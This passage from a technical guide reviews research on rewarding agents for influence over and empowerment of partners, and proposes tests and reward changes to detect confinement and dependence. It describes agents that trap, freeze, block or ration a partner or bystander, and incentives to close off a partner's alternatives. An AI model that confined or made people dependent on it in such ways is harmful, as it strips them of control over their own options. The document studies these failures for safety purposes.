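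The influence term worked as intended. With the other weights at their defaults, the companion followed the player through the corridor as long as the weight on influence was at least 0.3. In an open room, the influence term drew the companion towards the player, while the term for the player's empowerment discouraged it from standing directly in front of the player, where it would remove one of the player's moves. The companion therefore preferred the cells diagonally next to the player and blocked the player only when it couldn't avoid doing so.

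In another scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy whenever the player's empowerment had a positive weight, whatever the weights on influence and its own empowerment, so the influence term wasn't needed for the rescue. The researchers add that with no weight on the player's empowerment, the companion would not "care" about the player, because it would have no access to the player's sensors. But the influence reward is also calculated from the player's sensors, and an agent can't influence a dead player. The formula therefore implies that an agent rewarded only for influence should also shoot the enemy to keep the player alive.

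When enemies threatened both characters and the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. The influence reward is 0 whichever of them dies, so it can't have affected this choice. Given the weights, the companion should sacrifice itself if 0.5 times the player's empowerment exceeds 0.2 times its own.

To behave this well, the companion needed both the "trust" assumption about the player's behaviour and a rule that injuries reduce a character's abilities. In many games, a character with one health point left moves as well as a healthy one, so a companion that looks only two moves ahead has no reason to prevent nonfatal injuries. The researchers made each action succeed with a probability equal to the character's remaining share of health. After that, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

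### A villain that heals its victim

Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius used almost the same game to build an adversary. It planned three moves ahead and gave weights of 0.5 to its own empowerment, −0.5 to the player's and 0.1 to influence. In the best-known scene, the two characters stand on a platform surrounded by lava. Each has four health points and loses one for every step in the lava.

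Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the actions available to the adversary but kept its reward the same. When it could only walk, it moved close to the player and blocked the player's movement. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back until the player died. They then added an action that designers would normally give to a friendly character, which restored one of the player's health points. The adversary still pushed the player into the lava, but it began healing the player when the player was close to death, keeping the player alive with too little health to get back to the platform.

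This looks like confinement and rationing combined, but the researchers attribute it to the adversary's own empowerment rather than to the influence reward. A living player gives the adversary more outcomes to choose from, because the adversary can push the player around and see the results. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

The weights suggest how much the influence term could have contributed. If a dead player has no empowerment and can't be influenced, then keeping the player alive gives the adversary a higher reward when

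w · G + 0.1 · T > 0.5 · E

Here w is the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, G is the amount that a living player adds to it, T is the influence reward and E is the player's remaining empowerment. With w at 0, T would have to be more than five times E for the adversary to keep the player alive. This is possible because injury makes E small. Suppose a player with one of four health points can choose between stepping and staying put, and a step succeeds one time in four. This is the Z-channel of the pen example, with a capacity of 0.14 bits, so an influence reward above 0.72 bits would be enough. (This calculation comes from the formula, not from the paper.) Guckelsberger and colleagues give no figure for the reduced weight and no values for the separate terms. The experiment therefore shows that the adversary's own empowerment was needed in that scene, but not what a larger weight on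 influence would have done.

In a third experiment, the player walked along a corridor covered by three turrets, which the adversary could fire from another room by stepping on triggers. The researchers mapped the influence reward for different positions of the adversary and found that it peaked on and around the triggers for whichever turret could hit the player. The adversary fired the right turrets as the player passed and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. The influence reward was high at the triggers because a shot changes the player's health, which the player's sensors register. A trigger that healed a wounded player would have raised the reward for the same reason.

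The researchers also considered what the influence term would do by itself in a plain arena, and concluded that the adversary would move closer to the player. Jaques and colleagues later summarised the finding as a tendency simply to stay near the player. But the characters in that arena could only walk or wait, and nothing in it could lock anyone up, so an agent that stays close there might still confine the player if it had the means.

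The researchers call the study qualitative and exploratory. They couldn't try every combination of level and ability, so they concentrated on those that changed the behaviour most. Their scenes show that a coupled reward can produce this kind of cruelty, but not how often it would.

### Counting the outcomes

Guckelsberger later developed coupled rewards in a doctoral thesis, which the Game AI Research Group (2020) describes as a model for creative agents that support or challenge a partner. *A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis at Aalto University advised by Guckelsberger, added the numerical results that the earlier work lacked. It recorded 39,240 test runs on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program that plans by simulating many possible continuations of the game, and it played alongside characters with three different settings of the coupled reward.

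The player scored fewer points with the character meant to be antagonistic than with one that acted at random, so that setting worked. The supportive behaviour of the 2016 companion did not appear. The settings in the thesis still changed how often both the player and the other character chose each action, so the characters were responding to their rewards even where the player's score didn't benefit.

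For a designer, this weakens the 2016 result more than the 2018 one. A few well-chosen scenes showed a companion helping the player, but thousands of runs did not reproduce this, possibly because a score is a narrow measure of support. A companion that opened up options the player didn't use would raise the player's empowerment without changing the score. The comparison also provides little evidence about influence by itself, since a coupled reward includes an influence term whether the character is meant to help or to hinder.

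### Gains from influence in shared games

The most favourable evidence comes from agents that learn to cooperate. Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games where each agent earns reward for the apples it collects. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples regrow faster where more apples remain, so picking too fast depletes the orchard. In both games, each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to the others.

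Some or all of the agents also earned a reward for actually influencing what others did next. The researchers tried three versions. In the first, agents influenced others through their visible actions, and in the second through messages. In the third, each agent learned its own model of the others and used that model to estimate its influence on them. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

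| Agents' reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples, with a penalty for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Apples and influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Apples and influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Apples and influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

In all six results, agents rewarded for influence did better than agents rewarded only for apples, sometimes by more than double. In three of the six, they also did better than agents trained with the earlier method, which needed agents to see each other's rewards.

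The behaviour that produced the scores was mostly helpful. In one *Cleanup* game, the one agent with an influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple. Other agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any, so it influenced them by giving them useful information.

Influence through messages gave similar results. In the best *Cleanup* setting, the part of the agent that chose messages learned only from the influence reward, while the part that chose physical actions learned only from apples. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to using influence as the sole reward, although it rewards realised influence and applies only to the choice of messages. Across 100 training conditions for each game, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to collect more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34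 in *Harvest*.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be useful, because the listener is rewarded only for its own apples and can ignore a message that doesn't help. Influence was rare, exceeding its average in fewer than one step in ten. They add that the argument may depend on repeated meetings, in which listeners come to ignore a sender that lies. The argument also assumes that the sender can't change what the listener needs. A listener has good reason to follow a message about which depot holds a battery, even if the sender left the other depots empty.

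Group totals can hide individual losses. In *Harvest*, the researchers found that the total could become very high when one agent never learned to pick apples, since that left more for the rest. They discarded those runs. They also multiplied each total by a measure of equality, and the agents with an influence reward still scored higher. That is reassuring about how the apples were divided, but neither measure covers what each agent was able to do.

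### The trapped partner

Of the experiments in this literature, a smaller one by Jaques and colleagues comes closest to testing confinement. One agent starts inside a box. The other can open the box with a special action or keep eating apples, which never run out. An agent rewarded only for apples opened the box in 0% of runs, while one that also received the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. Its measured influence rose sharply when it opened the box.

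Jaques and colleagues reward realised influence, so the agent gets no reward from the box unless it sometimes opens the box. This explains the apparent contradiction with the pen example, in which the agent puts off release for ever.

Under a reward for potential influence, the box would work like the one-cell pen. Jaques and colleagues describe no way to shut the box again, so the agent would lose its reward by opening it, unless the freed partner kept responding to the agent in other ways. The 88% is therefore not evidence about this kind of reward.

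### Rewarding the follower

Two studies by van der Heiden, van Hoof, Gavves and Salge use potential influence, measured as the channel capacity from one agent's action to another's next action. In the earlier one, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, a speaker guides a listener to one of several landmarks. The harder version has six landmarks, six obstacles that the listener can't see, and only five symbols for the speaker to use. There, the influence term raised the share of episodes in which the listener reached its target from 40.5% to 61.1%, and lowered the share in which it hit an obstacle from 49.4% to 31.1%. In the easier version it made almost no difference, and the listener succeeded in 91.1% of episodes with it and 92.0% without it.

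The 2022 study repeated this kind of task with less training. The influence term again helped in the hard version, but this time it worsened performance in the easy one. In a middle version, with six landmarks and no obstacles, the listener's average distance from the target was 0.460 with the term and 0.440 without it. Van der Heiden and colleagues averaged their learning curves over only three training runs, so small differences like this one mean little.

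Both studies also tried the realised influence of Jaques and colleagues, which did worse on most measures than using no influence term. In the hard version of the 2022 task, it roughly doubled the listener's distance from the target, from 0.520 to 1.076, although the listener hit fewer obstacles. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that having to keep varying their actions hinders agents once they have found a good strategy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the baseline trained the agents together with shared information, while their version of realised influence trained them separately.

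The most important detail for a designer is that, in the 2020 speaker and listener task, the listener was the one learning to earn the influence reward. The reward encouraged it to respond more reliably to the speaker's symbols. The speaker had little to change, since nothing blocked its messages. The result shows that a team can do better when the follower is rewarded for being easy to steer. The task did not test what a speaker would do to a listener it couldn't retrain. These experiments made the partner more reliable by training it, and an agent assisting a person would have to make that person's responses more reliable in some other way.

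In another task in the 2020 study, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The researchers compared the influence term with *joint empowerment*, the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state of the world.

| Added to the task reward | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| Realised influence | 70.3% | 61.9% |
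| Potential influence on others' actions | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| Joint empowerment | 13.3% | 95.9% |

Joint empowerment is low wherever the agents have little room to manoeuvre, so it discourages them from crowding each other. It also reduced collisions in a driving simulator with three cars, from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles. The study didn't report results for the influence term in that simulator, so the driving results are evidence only about joint empowerment.

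### Whether the agents could have restrained anyone

An agent can't choose confinement in a task that doesn't offer it. The cooperative tasks offered very little.

| Task | What an agent could do to a partner | Whose reward the partner's success raised |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup and Harvest | Fine it, stop cleaning the river, or take apples | The partner's |
| Trapped partner | Let it out | The partner's |
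| Speaker and listener | Send a symbol | Both |
| Three landmarks | Get in its way | All three |

The strongest weapon in the first row was a beam that took 50 points from any agent it hit and 1 point from the agent that fired it. An agent could have used it to drive others away from the apples. But if the totals count fines, each hit took 51 points from the group, so the high scores suggest that agents did not use the beam heavily. An agent in *Cleanup* could also provide apples for everyone by cleaning the river, but any of the five agents could do this, so none had a monopoly.

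In the speaker and listener task, the speaker had no body, so it couldn't block, push or starve the listener. The two also shared a single reward, so trapping the listener would have lowered the speaker's own score. The agents at the landmarks could physically obstruct each other, but they also shared a reward and were penalised for collisions.

These experiments are therefore good evidence that rewarding influence can help when an agent can usefully influence another only through information, or when both want the same result. They also date from an earlier period of machine learning. The agents of Jaques and colleagues were small networks with a memory of 128 units, trained from scratch on one game. Their results don't show how a more capable agent would use a door or a rival's supply line if it had access to one.

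### Making an opponent steady

Another line of work rewards an agent for making its partner predictable, which is one of the two ways to raise an influence reward. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), an agent repeatedly meets the same opponent. It can't see the opponent's strategy, so it learns a compact description of that strategy from their past interactions. The agent earns a stability reward when its two most recent descriptions are close together. A weight β balances this against the task reward. At β = 0 the agent is rewarded only for the task, and at β = 1 only for keeping the opponent's strategy the same. The idea is that the best response is easier to find once the opponent's strategy stops changing.

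Stability and influence overlap only partly. A partner that goes to the café every day, whatever the agent does, is stable but gives an influence reward of 0. A partner that always follows the agent to one of four destinations gives a reward of 2 bits. Whether that partner counts as stable depends on whether the description of its behaviour includes the habit of following or only the places visited.

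The stability reward also lacks a safeguard that the influence reward has. An agent that welds a gate shut with its partner inside loses its influence reward, but its stability reward should be as high as possible, because the partner would then behave the same way in every interaction. This follows from the definition of the stability reward and isn't a finding of the paper. At lower values of β, the task reward may prevent the agent from confining its partner, but only if the task needs a partner that can move.

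An agent can learn to steer its partner without being rewarded for influence. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) rewards an agent only for the task, but adds up that reward over many meetings with the same partner. The agent learns to lead the partner towards strategies it can exploit for more reward later. The paper's example is a self-driving car that first gains the trust of a speeding driver and then gradually slows the driver down near roadworks. Most people would approve of that use. A designer who sees an agent steering its partner can't assume that an influence reward is responsible, since a task reward added up over many meetings may be enough.

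### Assistants and bystanders

Yang and colleagues (posted November 2025, since revised) provide the most systematic evidence on how often a helpful agent restricts somebody. Their assistant's reward does not include a bystander's empowerment, so any loss to the bystander is a side effect.

They measure the loss by comparison with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random:

disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

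J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. A positive result means the bystander had less control over its future with the trained assistant than with the random one. Empowerment here is the mutual information at the actions agents actually take, with no maximum over possible choices. In the experiments, it was estimated from how much the bystander's first move revealed about its position three steps later, with all agents moving at random in between. A bystander that the assistant is about to block therefore counts as free until the assistant blocks it.

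Their theorem gives a condition under which the loss must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of times that the trained assistant picks trade-offs beyond what the reference assistant would do, and let ε be the most that everything else could give back to the bystander. Then the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever

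η · δ > ε

For instance, if an assistant makes ten extra trade-offs, each of which takes at least 0.3 bits from the bystander, and everything else gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The theorem is essentially arithmetic, since losses that exceed all gains leave a net loss. It is useful to a designer because it directs attention to what the assistant does repeatedly, rather than to every harmful option in the environment, many of which a particular assistant may rarely use.

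Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts of their grid worlds, called Disempower-Grid, for each of four levels of ability. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
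|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the assistants is small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. More ability didn't always mean more harm. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered bystanders less often once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without hindering anyone.

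The researchers examined the layouts with the largest losses. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the goal the bystander kept trying to reach. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in the middle of it. In one layout, a box had trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This resembles the partner under the fallen tree, although here the assistant gained nothing from the trap and only lacked a reason to remove it. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

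These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would cause harm in ordinary surroundings, because the worlds were five cells by five and the generator always placed the user where boxes could trap it, to give the assistant something to do. The evidence is also indirect for an influence reward, because the assistant served a user and the losses fell on a third party whose movements it wasn't rewarded for determining. An influence reward would give the assistant a separate reason to favour having the power to freeze, which works like the one-cell pen.

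Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested 110 further layouts, and the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the combined reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached its goals more often, and the user reached its own less often. The researchers trace this idea to the joint empowerment of the 2020 study by van der Heiden and others. However, the sum counts what each person can do separately, while joint empowerment measures the capacity of all the agents' actions together, which can stay high even if one agent does nearly all the controlling.

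## Testing an agent for confinement and dependence

After training an agent on an influence reward, a designer can't tell from the reward alone what the agent does to its partner. In the yard with the one-cell pen, the agent earns 0.72 bits whether it holds the partner, lets it roam or opens the gate on request. The reward is 0 both when the partner has the key and when the agent has welded the partner in. The designer can separate these cases by measuring what the partner can do under several assumptions about the agent's behaviour. The worked figures in this section follow from the definitions and don't come from a published source.

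### Three readings of the partner's empowerment

The partner's empowerment depends on what the agent does while the partner acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build this into the calculation. For each action the human could take, they average over the robot's possible actions, weighted by how often the robot's policy picks each one. In the terms used here:

partner's empowerment(r, π) = max over p(b) of I(B; Sᴾ | r, π)

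B is the partner's actions and π is the agent's policy. Changing π gives three readings of the partner's empowerment. The *as-trained* reading uses the policy the agent actually follows. The *withdrawn* reading removes the agent and leaves everything else as it stood. The *obstructed* reading uses the policy that minimises the partner's empowerment.

The table gives all three for four states of the yard, assuming that the partner can reach any open cell within the horizon, knows it can ask for the gate, and has nothing else to fear from the agent.

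| State | Influence reward | As trained | Withdrawn | Obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held in the pen | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| At large, but the agent could recapture it | 0.72 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| In the pen, and let out on request | 0.72 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Partner has the key | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The as-trained reading identifies the held partner but misses dependence. It gives 3 bits for a partner that the agent lets out on request, although that partner would be stuck if the agent broke down. The withdrawn reading detects this dependence but misses a standing threat from the agent, because it leaves the agent out. It gives 3 bits for a partner that the agent could fetch back at any moment.

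The obstructed reading does register the threat, but it counts any power to obstruct against the agent, even if the agent never uses it. It therefore gives 0 for both a jailer and a gatekeeper who has never refused. A hospital robot strong enough to block a doorway would also score badly. The reading is more useful for comparing two designs for the same job than for deciding whether a single design passes.

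The most obstructive behaviour is sometimes a random mix of actions. Suppose the partner steers a cart left or right, and the agent can reverse the steering. If the agent always reverses it, or never does, the partner still has 1 bit of control over the cart, because each choice has a reliable result. If the agent tosses a coin each time to decide whether to reverse it, and the partner can't see how the coin landed, the partner has 0 bits. A designer who tested the agent's actions only one at a time would miss this.

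All three readings also depend on what the designer records. If the pen contains three light switches and the record includes the lights, a held partner can produce eight patterns and gets a reading of 3 bits, the same as a partner free to move around the yard. Recording only position avoids this. Another safeguard is a measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from Heitzig and Potham. It adds up the partner's chances of attaining each goal on a list if it tried. (The measure raises each chance to a power first, which makes no difference when every chance is 0 or 1.) If the goals are the eight cells, and the partner's current cell counts as attained, the base-2 logarithm of the sum is 3 for a free partner and 0 for a held one, however many switches the pen has.

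### Choosing a reference policy

The designer has to decide what to compare a reading with before calling it low. The reference could be a world without the agent, an agent that is present but idle, or one that acts at random. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes an absent agent from an idle one, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there, as a robot does if it switches itself off in a doorway and blocks the door.

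The choice can reverse the test's conclusion. Suppose the agent put the partner in the pen last week and now keeps the gate shut, so the as-trained reading is 0.

| Reference | What happens to the partner | Partner's empowerment | Loss due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was never there | Walks freely | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Agent is idle from now on | Stays shut in | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent opens the gate at random, half the time | Gets out half the time | 1.40 bits | 1.40 bits |

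The 1.40 bits is half of log₂ 7, because the partner can aim for any of the seven cells outside and gets there half the time. An absent agent is the right reference for judging the whole deployment, because comparing the agent with an idle one shows only whether it is making things worse now.

Comparing a trained agent with a reference agent that acts at random can reveal harm by omission. Yang and colleagues used this comparison and counted it as disempowerment when their assistant left a bystander trapped behind a box, because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Comparing it with an assistant that did nothing would have shown no loss. But a random agent also sometimes uses its harmful abilities, such as freezing the partner, which lowers the standard the trained agent has to meet.

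Idleness isn't always harmless either. Lindner and his co-authors give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably causes a crash. If the agent is supporting or transporting its partner, the reference policy should be a safe handover. They suggest designing such a policy from expert knowledge, though this takes time and isn't always feasible.

Comparing the partner with how it was on the first day goes wrong when the agent isn't the only source of change, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In their simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The meal counts as damage when compared with the starting state, so an agent penalised for damage takes the dish off the belt. A designer who compared a partner with its first day would likewise blame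 the agent for a rival supplier's unrelated bankruptcy.

Krakovna and colleagues also consider a reference case in which the agent behaves as it really did until the last step, then does nothing. Under this comparison, confinement counts as a loss only when the agent shuts the gate, because after that the gate would stay shut even if the agent did nothing. The comparison can miss delayed effects too, so they run the real and reference cases forward with the agent idle and compare what follows. A designer would need to do the same to notice that undercutting a rival this month leaves the partner with fewer options next month.

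Their measure of damage, relative reachability, is less suitable here. It averages how much harder each state of the world has become for the *agent* to bring about. An agent that locks its partner in a pen and keeps the key can still bring about every state by opening the gate, so the measure shows no loss unless it discounts for delay. Yang and colleagues raise a related objection, that a state can remain accessible only because somebody else provides the access.

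### Measuring before, during and after contact

After choosing a reference, the designer takes the three readings before the partner meets the agent, at intervals while they interact, and after they part. The designer needs the readings from before contact to tell whether the agent has taken anything away, because a partner that could never walk would also have 0 bits with the agent withdrawn.

In a simulation, the designer can run a copy of the world without the agent. One copy is enough only if nothing happens by chance. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a simulated world for studying side effects, samples many outcomes with the agent acting and many with it inactive, then compares the two distributions at the same time step. This takes a lot of computation, so it is most practical at the end of an episode. Outside a simulation, the designer can use similar partners that never meet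 the agent as the comparison.

Sometimes the designer has only records of what the partner tried to do and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs two averages from such records. P is the share of periods in which the partner achieves the goal it was pursuing, and K is the average number of goals it achieves per period, intended or not. With N possible goals, K/N is the success rate expected by chance, and the score is

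d = P · log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

The score is a lower bound on how much the outcomes reveal about what the partner wanted. Suppose there are four goals and the partner always achieves exactly one. If it achieves the intended goal 90% of the time, the score is 1.37 bits, and if it does so 50% of the time, the score is 0.21 bits. But if it never achieves the intended goal, the score rises to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. The designer should therefore check P first and use the score only when P is above K/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the score should be used for monitoring and kept out of the agent's reward, since rewarding a system for a measurement corrupts the measurement.

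### Removing the agent

The withdrawn reading predicts what would happen without the agent. In the removal test, the designer checks this prediction by taking the agent away, watching what the partner actually does, and repeating the readings until they level off. Watching the partner also reveals losses caused by false beliefs.

The result depends on when the designer removes the agent. If an agent pens its partner every night and releases it every morning, the partner is left with 3 bits if the designer removes the agent at noon, and 0 bits at midnight. The designer should remove the agent at several points in its routine and report the worst result as well as the average.

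Removing the agent's equipment in a separate trial also helps. If the partner gets away once the pen is gone, only the barrier was holding it. If it stays in its old cell or keeps returning to an empty depot, the agent has changed the partner's habits, beliefs or skills, and opening a gate won't be enough to free it.

If a partner regains a tenth of its remaining lost skill each week, it recovers 34% of the loss after four weeks and 90% after twenty-two. A four-week trial would therefore make a mostly temporary loss look permanent.

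### Adding an exit or a rival

An agent can pass the removal test because its partner already has alternatives. To find out whether the agent would leave those alternatives alone, the designer adds one that the agent can close, such as a second gate or a new battery supplier. The partner must be able to use it within the horizon, and closing it should not help the agent with its other tasks.

If the agent closes the exit, the designer can run two control trials to help work out why. In the first, the designer adds a similar door that the partner can't go through. If the agent shuts this door too, it may have a general tendency to shut doors. In the second, the designer retrains the agent with the weight on influence set to 0. If the agent then leaves the exit open, the influence reward was probably responsible.

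The designer can also vary how much reward the agent gives up by closing the exit. In the depot example, getting rid of the last rival is worth about 0.77 reward per step at a weight of 0.5. An agent pursuing that reward should keep the rival closed if doing so means giving up 0.6 per step, but leave it open if it means giving up 0.9. An agent that leaves an exit open may therefore do so only because closing it would lose too much reward, and could close exits where the loss is smaller.

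A few trials in which the agent leaves the exit open are weak evidence that it always will. An agent that closes the exit in 10% of trials has a 35% chance of never closing it in ten trials, and a 4% chance of never closing it in thirty. The designer should also count how often the partner uses the exit, since the agent may leave it open but make it slow, expensive or hard to find.

A learned policy may ignore an exit because it never encountered one in training. Continuing the training with the exit in place gives the agent a chance to learn how closing it affects its reward. An agent that recalculates its reward before each action doesn't need this further training, as long as its model includes the exit.

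### Exact calculation in small worlds

In a small world the designer can compute every reading exactly. If nothing happens by chance, the designer only has to count the states the partner can reach. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits over five steps, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable positions. If chance is involved, the designer needs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran it until its two bounds were almost equal and checked the first 150 results with a second program. A designer can first check that their program returns 0.72 bits for the one-cell pen.

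The horizon can make even an exact result misleading. The table compares a partner in the middle of a locked three-by-three room with one in an open field. Both can step in four directions or stay put.

| Horizon | Open field | Locked room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 3.70 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 5 steps | 5.93 bits | 3.17 bits |

With a one-step horizon, the lock makes no difference. A short horizon can also hide a threat. When recapture takes five steps, a three-step calculation gives the same four values as it would if the partner had the key.

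A very long horizon also hides confinement. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that over 100 steps, an agent in the maze could get from any square to any other, so every position has the same value. An agent could lock its partner up for the first fifty steps without changing that value, if the remaining fifty were enough to cross the maze. The designer should therefore test at several horizons, including some longer than the one the agent trained with.

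### Sampling and learned estimates in large worlds

Over long horizons there are too many action sequences to calculate empowerment exactly. One shortcut, which Salge, Glackin and Polani call impoverished empowerment, keeps only the most useful short sequences and extends those. Dropping sequences can only lower the calculated capacity, so the partner may look less free than it is. Using the shortcut for the influence reward makes the agent look less powerful, which is the more dangerous mistake.

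Another approach is to simulate many runs and count where the partner ends up. Yang and colleagues did this with randomly moving agents, although their definition of empowerment uses the assistant's actual policy. For a given state, their estimate is therefore the same whether the assistant would open the gate on request or never open it. The trained policy affects the estimate only through the situations it leads to.

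Randomising the partner's later moves also lowers the result. For example, a partner in a long corridor that must step left or right three times can choose between four final positions, or 2 bits, but this method would give 0.31 bits.

Too few samples cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If an agent carries its partner to a random one of 25 cells whatever the partner does, the partner's empowerment is 0. But with five possible actions and 100 runs of each, a standard approximation shows that chance patterns would produce an estimate of about 0.14 bits. The designer can check for this error by shuffling the actions among the recorded outcomes and recomputing the estimate.

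Learned estimates use prediction instead of counting. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict an agent's next sensor state, one from the current state alone and the other from the current state and the agent's action. The more accurate the second network is relative to the first, the more the action affects the next sensor state. A designer could give the second network the partner's action instead of the agent's.

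The link to empowerment depends on three assumptions: the networks' internal codes can be treated as the same variable, the difference between their errors matches the difference between the quantities those errors approximate, and raising the information that the code carries about the action also raises the information between the action and the next state. Even if they hold, the method gives only a lower bound. Massari and colleagues tested whether the estimate helped agents explore. In a world of three rooms, agents rewarded with it solved the task after an average of 0.67 million steps, compared with 6.7 million without it. This is evidence that the estimate helps exploration, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate enough to judge how free a partner is.

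Estimates from ordinary behaviour can also understate the power of a partner that pursues its goal predictably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that, once the goal is known, the actions of a person who pursues it without randomness provide no information. A free partner that walks straight to work every day could therefore look powerless. The designer has to test other actions in a simulation, or find occasions when the partner did something else.

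For continuous movement, Tiomkin and colleagues calculate how sensitive later states are to small actions and treat the result as a channel with Gaussian noise. This approximation is meant for weak actions and little noise, so it may miss a wall that the partner would hit only by moving further. The result also depends on the assumed noise level, so the designer should keep that assumption fixed when comparing readings. In one dimension, a signal three times as powerful as the noise gives 1 bit, and halving the assumed noise amplitude raises this to 1.85 bits. Shah and colleagues note that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

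A wrong model of the partner can distort any of these methods. Suppose the partner would be let out of its pen if it asked for the gate to be opened. If the designer omits asking from the partner's list of actions, the as-trained reading drops from 3 bits to 0, which is a false alarm. If the list includes asking but the partner doesn't know it can ask, the reading is 3 bits even though the partner never leaves the pen.

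## Changing the reward or the environment

A designer whose agent fails these tests can change the agent's reward, its allowed actions, or its environment. Most of these changes remove one reason for the agent to control the other agent but leave another in place. The worked figures below are derived from the definitions, except where the text names a published source.

### Adding the partner's empowerment

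The designer can reward the agent for what its partner is able to do, as well as for its influence. The 2016 dungeon companion did this, with a weight of 0.5 on the player's empowerment and 0.3 on influence. Without its third term, the companion's own empowerment, the reward is

score = 0.5 × partner's empowerment + 0.3 × influence reward

The table applies this to the four states of the yard with the one-cell pen. The columns use the as-trained, withdrawn and obstructed readings of the partner's empowerment.

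| State | As trained | Withdrawn | Obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in the pen | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| At large, but the agent could recapture it | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.22 |
| In the pen, and let out on request | 1.72 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Partner has the key | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The summed reward stops the agent from caging the partner, because on all three measures handing over the key scores far more than keeping the partner shut in. But if the designer measures the partner's empowerment with the agent acting as trained, handing over the key is still not the agent's best choice. An agent that opens the gate on request, or could fetch the partner back at any time, scores 1.50 for the partner's freedom and a further 0.22 for its own power over the partner. Under the withdrawn measure, the agent no longer gains by making the partner ask, but it still gains by being able to recapture the partner.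 Handing over the key scores highest only under the obstructed measure.

Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with an order of priority, so that the companion considers the player's empowerment first, then influence, then its own empowerment. This wouldn't help in the yard, because as trained, the last three states tie at 3 bits and the influence reward then breaks the tie against the key. Salge and Polani worry instead that under a strict order the lower terms would hardly ever count, because they expect small differences in the human's empowerment almost everywhere.

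The choice of measure also matters for supply. Suppose the agent that stocks one of four depots has one rival left. Closing the rival raises the influence reward from 0.45 bits to 2, which adds 0.47 to the score. The partner can still reach all four depots as long as the agent keeps it supplied, so the as-trained measure shows no loss and the agent closes the rival. If empowerment is instead measured with the agent withdrawn, over a horizon long enough for the battery to run down, the same closure reduces the partner's empowerment from 2 bits to 0. This subtracts 1.00 from the score, more than the closure adds, so the agent leaves the rival open.

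A serious drawback of the obstructed measure is that it gives the agent no credit for help it could withhold. If the partner can't walk and the agent can carry it to any of eight cells, the agent scores 0.90 for influence whether it carries the partner or ignores it. The measure also penalizes an agent merely for standing close enough to block a healthy partner's way, so the agent does best by staying out of reach.

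Splitting the weight is a reasonable compromise. With 0.25 on the as-trained measure and 0.25 on the obstructed one, a partner with the key is worth 1.50, a partner that the agent could recapture or one that it lets out on request is worth 0.97, and a held partner is worth 0.22. The agent also gains 0.75 by carrying the partner that can't walk. In this yard, if the two weights still add up to 0.5, any weight above about 0.07 on the obstructed measure makes the partner with the key worth the most. But the agent still has a reason to keep away from a partner that needs no help.

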